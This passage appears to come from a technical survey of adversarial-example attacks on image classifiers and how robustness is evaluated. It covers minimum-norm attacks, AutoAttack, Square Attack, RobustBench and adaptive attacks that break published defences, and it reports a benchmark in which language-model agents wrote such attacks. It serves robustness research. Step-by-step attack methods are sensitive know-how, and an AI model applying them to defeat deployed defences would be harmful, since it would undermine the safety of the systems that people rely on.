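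On the three models without a large gap, the two attacks were within 1.23 points of each other, and Auto-PGD was stronger on two of them. This fits the earlier evidence that Auto-PGD has a small average advantage, with exceptions. On the other four models, a fault in how Doldo and colleagues ran or scored Auto-PGD seems more likely than a real weakness in the attack, but nobody has identified one. Doldo and colleagues used AutoAttack's own code, and the type of network doesn't explain the gaps, since XCiT-L12 had an 11-point gap on CIFAR-10 but an ordinary result on CIFAR-100.

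## Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

PGD shows only whether it can fool the model within the budget ε. A minimum-norm attack has no budget and instead searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The size of the smallest one it finds is an upper bound on the image's robustness radius, but the radius may be smaller because the attack can miss smaller perturbations.

### The Carlini-Wagner penalty

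Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the requirement that the model be wrong with a penalty for its being right. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ).

The penalty is zero once t has the largest logit, and the constant c sets its weight. Suppose a single coordinate δ must reach 0.5 to fool the model, and the attack minimizes δ² + c·max(0, 1 − 2δ). If c is below 0.5, the minimum is at δ = c, which is short of the boundary, so the attack fails. If c is 0.5 or more, the minimum is at exactly 0.5, the robustness radius.

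On a real network, a large c makes the early steps reduce the penalty as fast as possible regardless of the perturbation's length, which can lead the attack to a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. When they compared versions of the attack, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

To keep every pixel valid, they write the perturbed image as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and search over w. Clipping the pixels after each step worked about as well. The average perturbation length on MNIST was 3.41 with clipping and 3.47 with tanh.

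The form of the penalty mattered more. Replacing the logits with cross-entropy raised the average perturbation length from 3.47 to 4.35. The attack moves away from the original image only if c is larger than one divided by the length of the penalty's gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient's length averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. So c must be about a million for the attack to start moving, although about 2 would be enough near the boundary.

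In ℓ2, the attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, their average length was 0.17 with the easiest target class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat, steps onto it and stops as soon as the input is misclassified.

The ℓ∞ norm is hard to minimise because it depends only on the largest coordinate. If two coordinates are at 0.50 and 0.49, a penalty on the norm pushes down only the first. The second can then grow to 0.51, and the two may keep alternating as the largest indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every coordinate that exceeds a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the coordinates are below it. They say that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks in every norm, but in their own results for CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, their ℓ∞ perturbations averaged 0.0092,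 while repeated sign steps with a search over ε averaged 0.0078.

### One step of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, has no penalty weight to search for and no step size. At the current image x′, it uses gradients to approximate the boundary between the true class y and each wrong class l by a flat one. The distance to that flat boundary in ℓp is

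|z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

which is the formula for the robustness radius of a linear classifier. FAB chooses the wrong class with the nearest boundary and then works as follows.

1. Find the point of the flat boundary closest to x′ among those with valid pixels. Call the move to it s.
2. Do the same from the original image x, and call that move s₀.
3. Go to (1 − a)(x′ + 1.05s) + a(x + 1.05s₀), and clip the pixels. The factor 1.05 carries the attack slightly past the boundary. The weight a is ‖s‖ / (‖s‖ + ‖s₀‖), up to a maximum of 0.1.
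4. If the model is now wrong, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and move a tenth of the way back to x.

Take an image of two pixels, (0.2, 0.2), and a model that is wrong when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack has reached (0.1, 0.8). This point is 0.1 short of the boundary, so the closest boundary point is (0.15, 0.85), at a distance of 0.05. From the original image, the closest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.3. The formula gives a weight of 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.14, which FAB reduces to 0.1. The new point is

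0.9 × (0.1525, 0.8525) + 0.1 × (0.515, 0.515) ≈ (0.189, 0.819).

The pixels add up to slightly more than 1, so the model misclassifies the image, and the perturbation size is 0.619. Without the pull towards the original, it would have been 0.653. Moving a tenth of the way back to the original gives about (0.190, 0.757), which the model classifies correctly, and the next step starts from there. Further steps bring the two pixel values closer together, and the attack approaches (0.5, 0.5), where the perturbation size equals the robustness radius of 0.3. FAB normally starts at the original image, and from there it would find that point almost immediately on a flat boundary. On a curved boundary, its early steps can take it away from the direct path to the closest point. After the last step, FAB searches the line between its best adversarial example and the original for a closer one.

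The projection also matters because it should respect the pixel range. Suppose the image is (0.2, 0.9) and the model is wrong when the pixels add up to at least 1.5. Raising both by 0.2 gives (0.4, 1.1), which DeepFool would clip to (0.4, 1). Those pixels add up to only 1.4, short of the boundary. FAB's projection accounts for the range and gives (0.5, 1), which is on the boundary.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the distance FAB computes, so it can't mask the gradient as it does for cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB lowered it to 0.3% with no adjustment. FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes, so Croce and Hein also provide a version that targets one wrong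 class at a time.

### Walking along the boundary

An attack that begins at the original image depends on the gradient there, which a defence may have masked. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, begin far away instead, at the closest test image that the model assigns to another class. A binary search along the line to the original finds the boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original. Each step s solves a small optimisation problem:

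minimise ‖x − x′ − s‖_p, subject to b·s = c, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and valid pixels.

Here b is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, and c is the change in that difference needed to return the image to the boundary. The limit r keeps the step short enough for the flat approximation to hold, and is the only setting that needs tuning. In the two-pixel example, a walk at (0.1, 0.9) with r = 0.02 moves to (0.2, 0.8), which reduces the ℓ2 distance from the original from 0.71 to 0.60.

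Brendel and colleagues compared this attack with PGD and with a version of PGD that uses the Adam optimiser. They tuned all three and ran each five times per setting. The table shows ℓ∞ accuracy on three of their six models.

| Model | Budget | PGD | PGD with Adam | Boundary walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
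| ImageNet, undefended | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

The walk found many perturbations that PGD missed on two of these models, but almost none on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. Other strong attacks had also improved on PGD by only a point or two on that network.

### One run for the whole curve

Once an attack has found a distance for every image, the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation has a distance of zero. If five images have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, measured accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at ε = 0.015 and 20% at ε = 0.04. PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

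Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 images on a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, using 100 restarts for both methods:

| Budget | PGD, one evaluation per budget | FAB, one evaluation in all |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| 4/255 | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| 6/255 | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.6% | 23.3% |
| 10/255 | 22.4% | 14.4% |

The five PGD evaluations took about 31,900 seconds and FAB took about 12,100. PGD could have saved some time by skipping images it had already attacked successfully at a smaller budget. Part of FAB's lead at the larger budgets may come from the loss function, since PGD used cross-entropy while FAB works with differences between logits.

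FAB is stronger than PGD in some settings and weaker in others. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, PGD reduced accuracy to 13.8% and FAB only to 23.8%. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, accuracy was 57.8% under PGD but 0.2% under FAB, which fits Mądry and colleagues' later finding that PGD had greatly overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness.

### Radius or accuracy at one budget

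That MNIST network also shows why it is useful to measure the whole curve. Under PGD, its accuracy was 87.6% at its training budget of 0.3, 64.7% at 0.325 and 13.8% at 0.35. Most of the images it classified correctly at 0.3 therefore had a robustness radius only slightly larger than that, which evaluators can't tell from the score at 0.3 alone. The whole curve also covers the large budgets that evaluators use to check whether an attack is working.

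The area under the curve summarizes it in one number that doesn't depend on a chosen budget. This area equals the average distance over all images, counting misclassified ones as zero. Many papers instead report the median distance, which is the budget at which half the images fail.

A fixed budget, however, corresponds to a stated threat. If the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8/255, success at 20/255 is irrelevant, and a perturbation that large may alter what the image shows. Suppose one model has a radius of 9/255 on every image, while another has 4/255 on half of them and 20/255 on the rest. The second has the higher average radius, 12/255, but an attacker limited to 8/255 can fool it on half the images and can't fool the first model on any. Using the same budget also makes scores easy to compare across papers, and the attack can stop as soon as it succeeds instead of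 continuing to shrink the perturbation.

Given these advantages, it makes sense to mark the stated budget on the curve and report the accuracy there. A report should still show the rest of the curve, since this takes little extra computation once the attack has measured the distances.

### Scoring attacks with AttackBench

Distances also make it possible to score the attacks themselves. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching for the smallest ε at which each succeeded. For each image, they then took the smallest distance that any attack had found, which gives the curve of an imaginary best attack. An attack's optimality is

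(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A_best),

where A is the area under the attack's own curve and A_best the area under the best one, both measured up to the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A₀ is the area if no attack ever worked, which is the model's ordinary accuracy times that budget. With A₀ = 0.09, A_best = 0.03 and A = 0.036, the optimality is 0.054/0.06 = 90%.

No attack averaged 100% across the models. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a version of Auto-PGD that targets several classes scored highest, at 97.6%, although it was designed for fixed budgets. The best attack designed to find minimum-norm perturbations scored 90.8%.

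An attack's score depended as much on its code as on its method. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 39.1% with its original code and 97% in another library, whose default loss was the difference-of-logits ratio instead of cross-entropy. The boundary walk in the Foolbox library scored 32% on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on only 42.9% of images with no limit on perturbation size. Failures without a size limit point to a fault in the code or in how the attack finds its starting images. The attack's original code was no better, since it could crash if any image lacked a misclassified starting point.

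### The attack frontier

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used this index to build groups of minimum-norm attacks. They call the best curve from a pool of attacks the attack frontier. Their pool has seven attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. Most can restart from random points, and all can target particular classes.

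Running everything would take too long, so they divide a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes) among the attacks with a greedy rule. Starting from zero queries, they repeatedly choose the increase in an attack's queries that adds the most optimality per extra query. If one attack would add 4 points for 400 queries and another 2 points for 100, the second goes first. In ℓ∞, the new version of Auto-PGD received 3,200 of the first 4,000 queries, so even this alternative to fixed budgets mostly runs a descendant of PGD.

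They chose the allocation on 17 defended models and tested it on 13 others. The table shows how many of those 13 it matched or beat AutoAttack on. The last column shows how much lower, on average, it brought accuracy than AutoAttack did.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard budget, 12,000 queries | Average gain at standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points |
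| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | −0.2 points |

The ℓ∞ result depends on the measure. The new attacks did better over the whole curve on ten models, but at the standard budget AutoAttack was stronger on eight. The comparison of whole curves is also approximate, because AutoAttack doesn't report distances. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which makes AutoAttack appear weaker than it is wherever the true curve falls below those lines. The new attacks led by 0.13 to 0.95 points of optimality on the ten models, small enough for this error to matter.

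The ℓ2 result is stronger, but it is narrower than "12 of 13" suggests because none of the 13 test models had trained against ℓ2 attacks. Twelve had trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change. Four of the 17 models used to choose the allocation had trained only against ℓ2 attacks, and on those the two methods were within 0.1 points at the standard budget. The large gains, such as a drop from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model, came on models attacked under a norm they had not trained against.

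The frontier is only the best result of the attacks in the pool. If all of them miss a small perturbation, an attack can score 100% and still overestimate the radius. Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool doesn't faithfully test defences that mask gradients, because it contains only gradient attacks. AutoAttack is not in the pool, so perturbations that only AutoAttack finds do not lower the frontier.

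Additional queries can only lower a measured curve, so a comparison between models can sometimes stop early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, more queries on the new model can't reverse the order. Scionis and colleagues conclude in such cases that the new model is less robust. This is certain only for the measured curves, since a stronger attack might lower the older model's curve too.

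### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking over that range. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. However, they saw only one pair of models change order in ℓ∞ above the standard budget, so nearly all the other changes must have happened at smaller budgets, where a model's accuracy on unaltered images has more effect on its rank.

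The proposed defence optimality index ranks models without requiring a choice of budget. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary defence that has, on each image, the largest distance of any model in the comparison. The index can rank two models differently from a fixed budget, as it does for a pair of CIFAR-10 models. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy, and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and the second model scores slightly higher on the index, at 60.4 against 59.5. The first is still the better choice against an attacker limited to 0.5.

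### Penalising size inside a fixed budget

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, combine the two approaches. Their method, from October 2026, keeps an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and subtracts a size penalty from the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖∞, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and valid pixels.

This is the kind of penalty that made Carlini and Wagner's attack oscillate. Dai and colleagues handle it with a second variable v, using the fact that λ‖δ‖∞ is the largest value of δ·v over all v with an ℓ1 norm of at most λ. If u is the direction that the original attack would take, one round is

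δ_new = P(δ + αu − αv),

v_new = P₁(v + β(2δ_new − δ)),

where P is the usual projection, P₁ projects onto the ℓ1 ball of radius λ, and β sets how fast v grows. The variable v builds up on coordinates that stay large and pushes them back. Because it carries over from one step to the next, it can act on many coordinates at once.

They tested it on transfer attacks, which make a perturbation on one model and use it against others. The success rates below are averages over eight models, including the one used to make the perturbation. MI-FGSM adds momentum to sign steps. OPS was the strongest attack they tried. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures how close the altered image is to the original, with higher values for smaller changes.

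| Attack | Success, without → with penalty | PSNR, without → with penalty | Approximate distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% → 32.31% | 28.61 → 30.61 | 0.59 → 0.47 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% → 44.19% | 26.92 → 29.48 | 0.72 → 0.53 |
| OPS | 96.10% → 95.66% | 26.18 → 27.00 | 0.78 → 0.71 |

The penalty hardly changed the success rates. In most of the experiments it did not reduce the largest change either, since at least one coordinate reached 16/255 with or without it. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer coordinates end at the limit, but they did not count them. Their PSNR figures support part of this explanation, because they show that the perturbations became shorter in ℓ2, by about a quarter for MI-FGSM, and so moved away from the corners of the cube. For pixels between 0 and 1, PSNR is −20 log₁₀ of the root-mean-square change, so dividing 10^(−PSNR/20) by ε gives roughly the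 distortion ratio in the last column.

Lowering ε would also make perturbations less visible, so Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. At equal success rates, the penalised attacks mostly gave better image quality. Dai and colleagues had chosen λ separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images on which they reported the main results, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new images. The comparison also showed that judging attacks at a shared budget can be misleading. At 16/255, PGD's perturbations look less visible than those of stronger attacks, but PGD also succeeds much less often. To succeed about half the time, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while one of the stronger attacks needed only 6/255.

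## Attack ensembles and how far measured robustness falls

Attacks with different losses, starting points and step rules often fool a model on different images. An evaluator can therefore run a group of attacks, called an attack ensemble, on every image and count an image as robust only if every attack fails.

### The worst result for each image

Suppose three attacks try to fool a model on five images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered:

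| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 2 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 3 | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 4 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Measured accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The worst-case accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so adding an attack can make the estimate more accurate but never less. Attack C is the weakest of the three, but only C breaks image 3, so adding it to A and B lowers the measured accuracy from 40% to 20%. Averaging the three accuracies would give 67%, which is misleading because an attacker with all three can use whichever one works.

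### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, since badly chosen settings had spoiled many earlier evaluations. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy loss and one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine highest-ranked wrong classes.
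3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack, with 100 steps for each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with one run of up to 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. This saves time without changing which images count as broken. An image that survives all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries.

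Croce and Hein chose different kinds of attack because almost any single one can fail badly. They compared each attack with the best one on the same model, across the 49 models described below. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack each fell almost 90 percentage points short on at least one model, and FAB fell 59 points short. Targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points behind.

The two targeted attacks also did better than untargeted versions with five restarts. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, targeting lowered accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons for Auto-PGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. On one CIFAR-10 model, it lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD from 48.41% to 35.93%. Targeting usually made both attacks weaker on MNIST, but Square Attack was stronger there anyway.

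On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, AutoAttack measured 44.04%. MultiTargeted had needed up to 180,000 gradient computations per image to reach 44.05%.

### How Square Attack works

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. The attacker needs the model's scores but not its weights.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, set the change to each colour channel to +ε or −ε at random.
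2. Place a square of side h at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, pick +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip the perturbation to the cube and the image to the pixel range.
5. Run the model. Keep the change if it reduces the true class's lead over the best wrong class, and undo it otherwise.
6. Stop if the model is wrong. If not, return to instruction 2 until the queries run out.

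Adding 2ε and then clipping sets a coordinate to +ε, whether it started at −ε or +ε. With a budget of 8 levels, a coordinate at −8 moves to +8, while one already at +8 moves to +24 and is clipped back to +8. If four neighbouring values in one channel are (+8, −8, +8, −8) and a square adds 16 to the middle two, the result is (+8, +8, +8, −8). The attack keeps this change if the true class's lead falls, say from 1.2 to 0.9, and undoes the next square if it raises the lead to 1.0.

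Every perturbation Square Attack tries is therefore at a corner of the cube, except where the limits on pixel values prevent it. The corner search by Moon and colleagues also switches blocks of pixels between extremes, but its blocks lie on a fixed grid, whereas Square Attack can place a square anywhere in the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares to suit the filters in convolutional networks. They also found these networks particularly sensitive to thin stripes.

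The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as Auto-PGD's steps do. With AutoAttack's settings, the sizes for a 32 × 32 image are:

| Queries | Share of pixels | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80% | 29 |
| 11–50 | 40% | 20 |
| 51–200 | 20% | 14 |
| 201–1,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 5% | 7 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 1.25% | 4 |

The schedule was meant for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops halfway through, so it never reaches the smallest squares, whose sides are 3 and 2 pixels.

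The ℓ2 version picks two square windows, sets the perturbation in one to zero and enlarges the perturbation in the other so that the total ℓ2 norm stays the same. If the perturbations in the two windows have norms of 0.3 and 0.4, the enlarged one ends with a norm of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth function approaches a point where the gradient is zero, if the random changes meet certain conditions. The square-shaped changes in the ℓ∞ version of their Square Attack don't directly meet one of these conditions, so the evidence for that version is mainly experimental. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ version needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the previous best ℓ∞ attack.

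Square Attack is usually weaker than a good gradient attack when the gradients are sound. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 kept 66.63% accuracy under Square Attack and 59.54% under targeted Auto-PGD. Square Attack's main use in the ensemble is to check the gradient attacks, since masking a model's gradients does not stop it.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception had 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% in its developers' test, which used 180 restarts of 200 PGD steps.

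The 13 models with large drops did not all fail to the same degree:

| Models | Number | Reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no robustness left | 6 | 15.5–64.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Variants of adversarial training | 5 | 57.2–68.7% | 26.9–36.6% |
| k-winners-take-all network | 1 | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| New training loss with adversarial training | 1 | 55.0% | 43.5% |

Most of the other 36 models were adversarially trained, and most lost only a few points. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The largest drop among the 36 was 9.15 points, on a CIFAR-100 model with a reported accuracy of 28.1%, so that model lost about a third of its measured robustness.

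Adversarial training alone therefore did not guarantee a reliable score. One of the five variants in the table had the highest reported robust accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 36.45%, and it ranked 17th of 25, well below the much older network from Mądry's group.

On one MNIST model, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. The model's developers had reported 96.38%, AutoAttack measured 93.96%, and a verifier proved that the true figure is at least 93.32%. This result is little evidence of AutoAttack's accuracy on larger networks, where such proofs are usually infeasible.

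Croce and Hein also tested nine pairings of a randomised model with a perturbation budget. They averaged each gradient over 20 random draws and left out FAB, because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary and a small random variation can undo them. Measured accuracy fell in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

### Three causes of failure

One defence trained several networks to disagree with one another, in the hope that a perturbation would not fool them all. At a budget of 0.02, one version fell from a reported 30.4% to zero under AutoAttack. Its developers had used ten steps of ε/10, which leave no margin for changes of sign in the gradient. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same defence at a budget of 0.01:

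| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Boundary walk on the remaining images | 0% |

Better settings for ordinary PGD accounted for 41 of the 48 points.

The measured robustness of another defence depended on the loss used in the attack. The defence replaced cross-entropy during training with the distance between the network's output and a fixed target for each class, and its developers reported 31.4% robust accuracy without adversarial training. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely affected the model, leaving its accuracy at 89.48%, but the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss reduced accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 0.5% by attacking the distance to the targets directly.

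The four attacks together lowered the k-winners-take-all network's measured robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. FAB broke no images, targeted Auto-PGD left accuracy at 32.34%, and Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.44%.

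AutoAttack showed that the robustness claim for this k-winners network was false, but still greatly overestimated its robustness. Croce and colleagues lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40% by using 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient by measuring how the loss changed under 20,000 small perturbations of the image. With 100 PGD steps, this lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. The k-winners layers had made the network less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

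### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for their leaderboard, RobustBench. They run the test themselves and exclude three kinds of defence on which standard attacks are unreliable:

- models whose gradients are generally zero;
- models that make random choices when classifying an image;
- models that run an optimisation loop when classifying an image.

A new entry also needs a public paper, and its developers normally have to share the trained model. The organisers can temporarily list a model without this and mark it as unverified. The leaderboard shows which models used extra training data, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

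AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks, or more than 20 additional images out of 10,000. The organisers added this rule because of the k-winners network, which was the only flagged entry when they described the rule. The warning can't detect a model on which both kinds of attack fail.

In early 2021, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers had added MultiTargeted runs to their own evaluation and measured 66.56%. For the next two models, the added runs changed the result by 0.01 and 0.06 points. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 collection has 75.28% robust accuracy, almost nine points higher than the top model in early 2021.

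Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, retested several leading models with a different combination of attacks from the leaderboard's. The highest robust accuracy was 74.1% on CIFAR-10, 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and 58.5% on a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255.

### How close plain PGD comes

Doldo and colleagues also compared their fixed-step PGD results for 12 models with the RobustBench scores. The two were within one point of each other on four of the five ImageNet models, within three points on the three CIFAR-10 models, and within seven points on the four CIFAR-100 models.

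They suggest that PGD may be more accurate on larger images. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between those two datasets. The number of classes, the choice of models and the use of cross-entropy could all contribute. An older ImageNet model is also a counterexample, as Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at 31.0% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 27.6% under the whole ensemble.

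An error of one point hardly matters for judging whether a defence works at all, but it matters for ranking, because only 0.69 points separated the top two CIFAR-10 models in early 2021. Doldo and colleagues suggest running PGD first and using the slower attacks only on the images where PGD fails.

### Why a fixed ensemble can still fail

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal rule that, for any given attack, one can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples is an accidental case, since it resisted FGSM but not PGD. If designers check a defence's AutoAttack score during development, the defence could similarly end up resisting AutoAttack without being robust.

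An adaptive attack avoids this by targeting the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 published defences they studied, even though the developers had already tested nearly all of them with some form of adaptive attack. The developers of 12 defences confirmed the results, and the developers of the other one did not reply. The table shows three examples on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | What the new attack did | Reported | After |
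|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of networks trained on different groupings of the classes | Removed numerically unstable operations and targeted each wrong class | 57% | 5% |
| A classifier with a separate detector for each class | Fooled only the target class's detector, not all of them | 30% | 11% |
| Predictions averaged over random blends with other images | Averaged the gradient over the blends | 57% | 43.9% |

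The last defence also used adversarial training, which gave 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all of the defence's remaining robustness came from an existing method.

The difficulty in these attacks was finding which part of the defence mattered and writing a loss whose maximum corresponds to a successful attack. None of them required a new optimisation technique. In the second example, the original attack was designed to fool every detector at once, although the defence uses only the one for the predicted class, so even a perfect solver could have missed adversarial examples.

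AutoAttack can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images, because the attack must also evade the detector. One such defence adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change more or less than they would for an unaltered image. Ordinary PGD tends to produce images whose logits change too little under noise, so the defence detects them. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an unaltered image from another class and searched for a perturbation that made the attacked image's logits match those of the chosen image. This lowered accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise lowered it to zero.

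Some newer defences come with their own adaptive tests. Wang's defence compares an image's internal features with an average for each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Small changes can switch which class an image counts towards, so the output jumps and the gradients become unreliable for standard attacks. Wang therefore makes adversarial examples on two stand-in models, tests them on the real one, and also runs Square Attack on it. The defence scored 0.4 to 5.6 points higher than the original models.

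That comparison probably favours the new defence. One of the stand-ins is essentially the original classifier, so the attack targets the original model directly but has to transfer to the new one. Some of the gain may therefore come from perturbations that failed to transfer. When others evaluated adversarially trained models in 2020, measured robustness often fell by as much as Wang's typical gain.

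### Can an AI agent design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could devise such attacks. They narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 distinct defences with public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

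The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed images within a budget. It can write and run programs, and works through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and extend that to a multi-step attack. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered images.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises, or 75%. On the real implementations, the paper gives its success rate as 17% in one place and 13% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the exercises, breaking 13, but better on the real code, breaking 11 of 51. The number of real defences on which it completed each task shows where it failed:

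| Task | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence | 31 of 51 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Successful multi-step attack | 11 |

Of the agent's 40 failures, 29 came before it had a gradient to follow. Some of these were ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures involved masked gradients. For example, the agent replaced an operation's missing gradient with one unrelated to the defence.

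A score of 100% may also be impossible, because the collection includes at least one form of adversarial training, and a model trained that way can keep more than half its accuracy under the best known attacks. The success rule doesn't require the lowest possible accuracy, so an agent could break a defence and still overestimate its robustness.

Both models date from early 2025 or before, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so these figures no longer reflect what an AI agent can do. Even then, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so an automated adaptive attack could become a cheap addition to a standard evaluation.

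### Cost, redundancy and narrow tests

Like PGD, AutoAttack uses most of its computation on images that it never breaks. On the Carmon2019 model, it left 59.53% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images unbroken. It ran 1,900 gradient steps on each of those images, about 11.3 million in total, plus almost 30 million Square Attack queries. Doldo and colleagues measured 62.01% robust accuracy on the same model with 6.2 million PGD steps, or 3.4 million when they stopped each run at the first repeated perturbation. AutoAttack therefore needed several times as much computation to lower measured robustness by another 2.5 points.

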